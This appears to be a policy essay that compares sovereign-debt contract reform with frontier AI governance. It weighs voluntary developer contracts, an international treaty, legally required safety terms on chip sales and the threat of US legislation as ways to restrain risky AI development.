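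| Does the term cost its adopter much? | No. The highest estimate for Mexico was under 0.25 percentage points of interest. | Yes, if it slows development. Anthropic delayed part of a model's training by at least six weeks. |
| Do parties sign before they know which side they will be on? | Mostly. Mexico did not expect to use its clause. | Only in part. The United States and China know which of them is ahead. |
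| Can others see a breach? | Yes. Everyone knew that Argentina had defaulted on 30 July 2014. | Often not. A company can use a new model in its own research without telling anyone. |
| Can the parties repair a failure? | Usually, but slowly. Argentina paid its holdouts more than 14 years after its default. | Not always. Nobody can recall published model weights. |
| Does the change keep up with the risk? | It took 29 years from the first official appeal for the enhanced clause to reach 79% of bonds. | The cost of a given capability may fall tenfold in a year. |

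The most important difference is who an agreement can bind. A stronger voting clause could have bound Hamilton because it owned a bond, but no vote among the companies that signed in Seoul could bind DeepSeek, which did not sign. Banks that lend to governments are also outside the bond contracts, but most favoured creditor clauses can put pressure on them because they want the government to repay them. An AI developer outside an agreement may want nothing from its members, unless they control its supply of chips.

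No court has the authority over the world's AI developers that New York and English courts have over international sovereign bonds.

The comparison works better for a common format for reporting incidents than for a costly delay before release. Once most developers used the format, the others would find it useful too, much as bond issuers benefit from a familiar clause.

Majority clauses were easier to accept because investors buying a bond do not know whether they will later side with the majority or against it. AI developers know roughly who is ahead, but not whose model will first fail a particular safety test. A rule that stops any developer whose model fails would therefore be easier to agree on now than after one company's model has failed. The leader would still object if the rule gave its rivals time to catch up.

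Breaches are harder to see in AI than in sovereign debt, although governments also hide debts in state-owned companies. To expose these debts, Makoff suggests adding reporting duties to bond contracts and making IMF loans depend on full disclosure. In AI, even the rules can be secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken them. Bullock, in a commentary first published by Lawfare, describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test new models' hacking abilities before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government did not publish the programme's rules. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, asked President Trump to release them.

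Debt contracts improved because lawyers could study each failure and write a better clause. People in the debtor countries suffered during the delays, but the next restructuring went better. Mengesha doubts that AI governance can rely on learning from failures this way, because accidents may become more severe while the time to respond gets shorter. The method can still work for limited incidents, such as the break-ins of 2026, but not for an accident that leaves nobody able to apply the lesson.

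The speed of AI development makes waiting even riskier. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expected the cost of any given capability to fall about tenfold within roughly a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in three years, and far more people could afford it.

New rules could take effect faster for AI than for sovereign debt. Governments' old bonds can remain outstanding for decades, so a clause in new bonds takes a long time to cover most of the debt. Companies replace their AI models much sooner, so a rule for new models could cover most commercial use within a few years. Models with published weights are the exception, since anyone can keep using them.

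### Hard law, soft law and the decision to stop

In Brooks's summary, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe law as harder or softer along three dimensions. Obligation is how firmly a rule binds, precision is how exactly it defines what to do, and delegation is how far a third party can interpret and enforce it. The Joint Commitment scores low on obligation and delegation, while MIRI's proposed treaty would score high on all three.

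Abbott and Snidal argue that governments often have good reasons to choose softer law, because it is easier to agree on, takes less power away from states and leaves room to learn when the future is uncertain. These reasons also apply to AI, but a soft rule does little to stop a developer that gains by breaking it.

Bond contracts avoided this trade-off. They are precise, binding and enforceable in court, yet they needed no treaty. Brooks concludes that contracts succeeded where treaties met too much political opposition and non-binding principles achieved too little. AI contracts could have the same strengths, but only among companies willing to sign them.

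Brooks also distinguishes between the decision to restructure and the process that follows. Clauses improved the process, but powerful governments wanted to keep deciding case by case when a restructuring should begin. The IMF had a rule against large loans to countries with unsustainable debts, which put pressure on those countries to restructure. In May 2010 it changed the rule so that it could lend Greece €30 billion without a restructuring, but Greece restructured anyway two years later.

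The AI equivalent is the decision to stop developing a dangerous model, which companies have been reluctant to commit to. The Greek case suggests that even a clear rule may not last if the people who must apply it can also change it. Even with better tests, a stopping rule therefore needs an enforcer that would not lose out if development stopped.

### One institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) ask whether one international body should govern AI or many should share the work. A central body can have great influence. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO). A central body can also save money, which helps poorer countries and charities that cannot afford to send experts to dozens of separate meetings.

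Separate bodies may also work against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries replaced chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. They took almost three decades to agree on an amendment to reduce hydrofluorocarbons.

But a central body can take years to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Once a central body exists, companies that want to weaken its rules have only one institution to lobby, and a body that fails may discourage better attempts.

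Negotiators of a central treaty also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Those who negotiated the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations weak so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. Cihon and colleagues suggest that smaller agreements on particular subjects might bring in powerful states that would reject a comprehensive one.

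Countries can also move a dispute to whichever body suits them. Rich countries moved negotiations over intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO. Developing countries tried something similar in 2014 when they took their debt treaty proposal to the UN General Assembly, but had little success.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but a badly designed one could be worse than none. They recommended watching whether the existing bodies learned to fill the gaps between them. The results since 2020 have been mixed. California turned companies' published safety frameworks into a legal duty, the kind of cooperation they hoped for, but the two main pledges of late 2026 had different members and promises.

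### The case for contracts and standards first

Contracts can start small and improve. In 2003, according to Makoff, the IMF argued that bond contracts would never count votes across all of a country's bonds, but the market accepted contracts that did so in 2014. AI rules need the same room to change. Ball points out that many legal thresholds based on the size of a model's training run would not have covered the first reasoning models, which improved through a different kind of training.

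Ball proposes that governments license several private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over their users' misuse of the models. The bodies could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

If certification cost a developer $200 million and saved it $500 million in expected damages, the developer would join without a government order. A developer that expected to pay only $50 million in damages, perhaps because it would go bankrupt before paying more, would stay out.

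The main objection to voluntary contracts is that they attract companies with a lot to lose and may miss the most reckless ones. Bond contracts also improved in 2014 only after a damaging lawsuit against Argentina, and with AI there may be no chance to improve contracts after serious harm has occurred.

Supporters can reply that an agreement can be useful even if not everyone joins. In the earlier example of five developers that might each cause a disaster, the yearly risk fell from 41% to about 14% when four of them were careful. That is a good reason to begin with contracts now, but it doesn't justify relying on them alone, especially if the fifth developer publishes its weights.

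### The case for a treaty first

Holdouts in a debt crisis can claim only what the country owes them. Greece kept paying its holdouts because their claims came to €6.4 billion, a small part of its debt. The harm from a dangerous AI model has no such limit, so one outsider can harm the members of an agreement far more than they benefit from their own restraint.

Scholefield and colleagues give further reasons to prefer international agreements to national rules. Chips pass through several countries before they reach a data centre, so inspectors need international cooperation. AI accidents can also spread across borders, and competing states may neglect safety. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* adds that the companies and states with the most power over AI have the least interest in regulating it. If so, waiting for them to adopt strict standards voluntarily could take too long.

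Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that good arguments do not produce treaties until incentives change. The naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War, despite its enormous cost. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. An AI treaty would also need ways to verify compliance and respond to cheating, and these do not fully exist. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons from earlier security agreements, left both for future research.

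Supporters of the treaty can reply that incentives may change suddenly and that governments should be ready. Chatham House argues that draft commitments would let states act much faster in an AI crisis than starting from scratch. It also notes that a crisis can let officials bypass veto points, though they still need suitable legal channels to carry out their decisions. This is a convincing reason to draft the treaty now, but not to postpone other measures until states ratify it.

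### The case for standard terms required by law

A third approach is a law or treaty that requires private parties to use standard terms, as the euro area did with majority clauses. For AI, the countries that supply advanced chips and computing power could require a safety term in every large sale. The buyer would have to accept outside tests, and the seller would have to cut off a buyer that refused. A public agency could sue either for ignoring the term.

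This would correct the main weaknesses of voluntary contracts with gatekeepers. The developer's own government would not have to join, as long as the developer still needed chips from the members. Chip suppliers could then play the role that New York and English courts play in sovereign debt.

A country can also regulate AI alone. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that international agreements seem years away, so Congress should act first. It recommends standards written by industry and civil society, audits by certified outside groups, and civil and criminal penalties.

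The approach has political limits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that American states had passed modest AI laws that reflected what companies already did, while the strictest bills failed. A required term might therefore change very little. Its adoption could also be delayed, as has happened with the euro area's newer voting clause, which has waited years for Italy to ratify an unrelated reform. A country that made its own advanced chips could avoid the term.

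Legislators can reduce the risk of delay by putting only the basic duty in the law, letting specialists revise the tests, and keeping the measure separate from other disputes. The law still has to set a minimum, because soft standards do not always lead to hard ones. In *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) say the two can undermine as well as complement each other. Opponents of a law could cite a weak private standard as a reason not to pass it, just as Mexico's bond was used as an argument against the SDRM.

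No measure fully solves the problem of a country with its own chips. Required terms would gain time, but only an agreement with that country could bring lasting restraint.

### Could the threat of a law move AI companies?

Most participants Gelpern and Gulati interviewed thought the SDRM had helped majority clauses spread. AI companies have also acted when legislation seemed closer. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) reports that OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation in early June 2026, the same week that the White House issued its executive order and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill. Seven weeks later, the two representatives introduced the draft's main safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

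OpenAI's plan resembles Mexico's decision to choose its own terms before others chose them. But Mexico put its clause into a contract, while OpenAI published a proposal. The timing is also weak evidence that the bill caused the change, because new models' hacking abilities had already alarmed officials that spring.

Some companies may not see a law as a threat. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes Axios columnists who described Anthropic and OpenAI as "begging" for limits, and suggests the companies may want rules that keep out competitors. A company that welcomes a law has little reason to adopt safety terms to avoid it. The threat would have to be something it likes less, such as strict liability, which would make it pay for harm even if it had been careful.

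A shared threat also creates a free rider problem. Suppose a law would cost each of five developers $1 billion, while voluntarily accepting outside tests would cost each $200 million. Each company that accepts the tests makes the law 5 percentage points less likely. A company acting alone would spend $200 million to save an expected $50 million. If all five acted, each would save an expected $250 million and come out $50 million ahead, but each would do better still by leaving the tests to the other four. Mexico faced less of this problem because its clause cost it almost nothing.

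Congress could solve the problem by exempting companies that had already accepted equally strict tests. If the law had a 40% chance of passing, the exemption would save a company an expected $400 million, twice the cost of the tests, so the company would have a reason to accept them whatever its rivals did.

The November 2026 elections made such a threat more believable. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reported that Democrats might hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of 435 House seats. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require. Hashim expected a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models.

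President Trump could still veto a strict bill. With every member voting, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats with 56 senators and 261 representatives would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to join them. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to favour a lighter law. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong one after such a Republican defeat, partly because AI companies are likely to soften their opposition. Until Trump or enough Republicans commit to supporting a strict bill, companies can reasonably doubt that it will become law.

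Congress's record is another reason for doubt. *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) warns Democrats against repeating their mistakes with social media, which Congress debated for years without passing meaningful regulation. *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht) predicts that the best opportunity for AI legislation will fall between the midterms and the next primaries, which leaves little more than a year.

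A credible threat would therefore need a published bill with a date for a vote, and enough Republican support to survive a veto. It would also need a clear exemption, so that companies knew how to avoid the harsher rules. In 2002 the banks could not get a deal on majority clauses because the United States would not agree to drop the SDRM in return.

State laws make the threat stronger because they do not need Trump's signature. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the sponsors of three such laws, calls the recent hacking incidents a warning. Congress could offer to lower companies' costs by replacing the states' different rules with a single national one if the companies accepted mandatory tests. Giving up the state laws before the tests were in force would remove much of the pressure.

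A US law would not have the SDRM's international reach, since an IMF amendment would have bound every member country. Congress could make testing a condition of selling AI in the United States, and foreign developers that wanted American customers would have to comply. But the law would have little effect on a developer that published its weights abroad and sold nothing in America.
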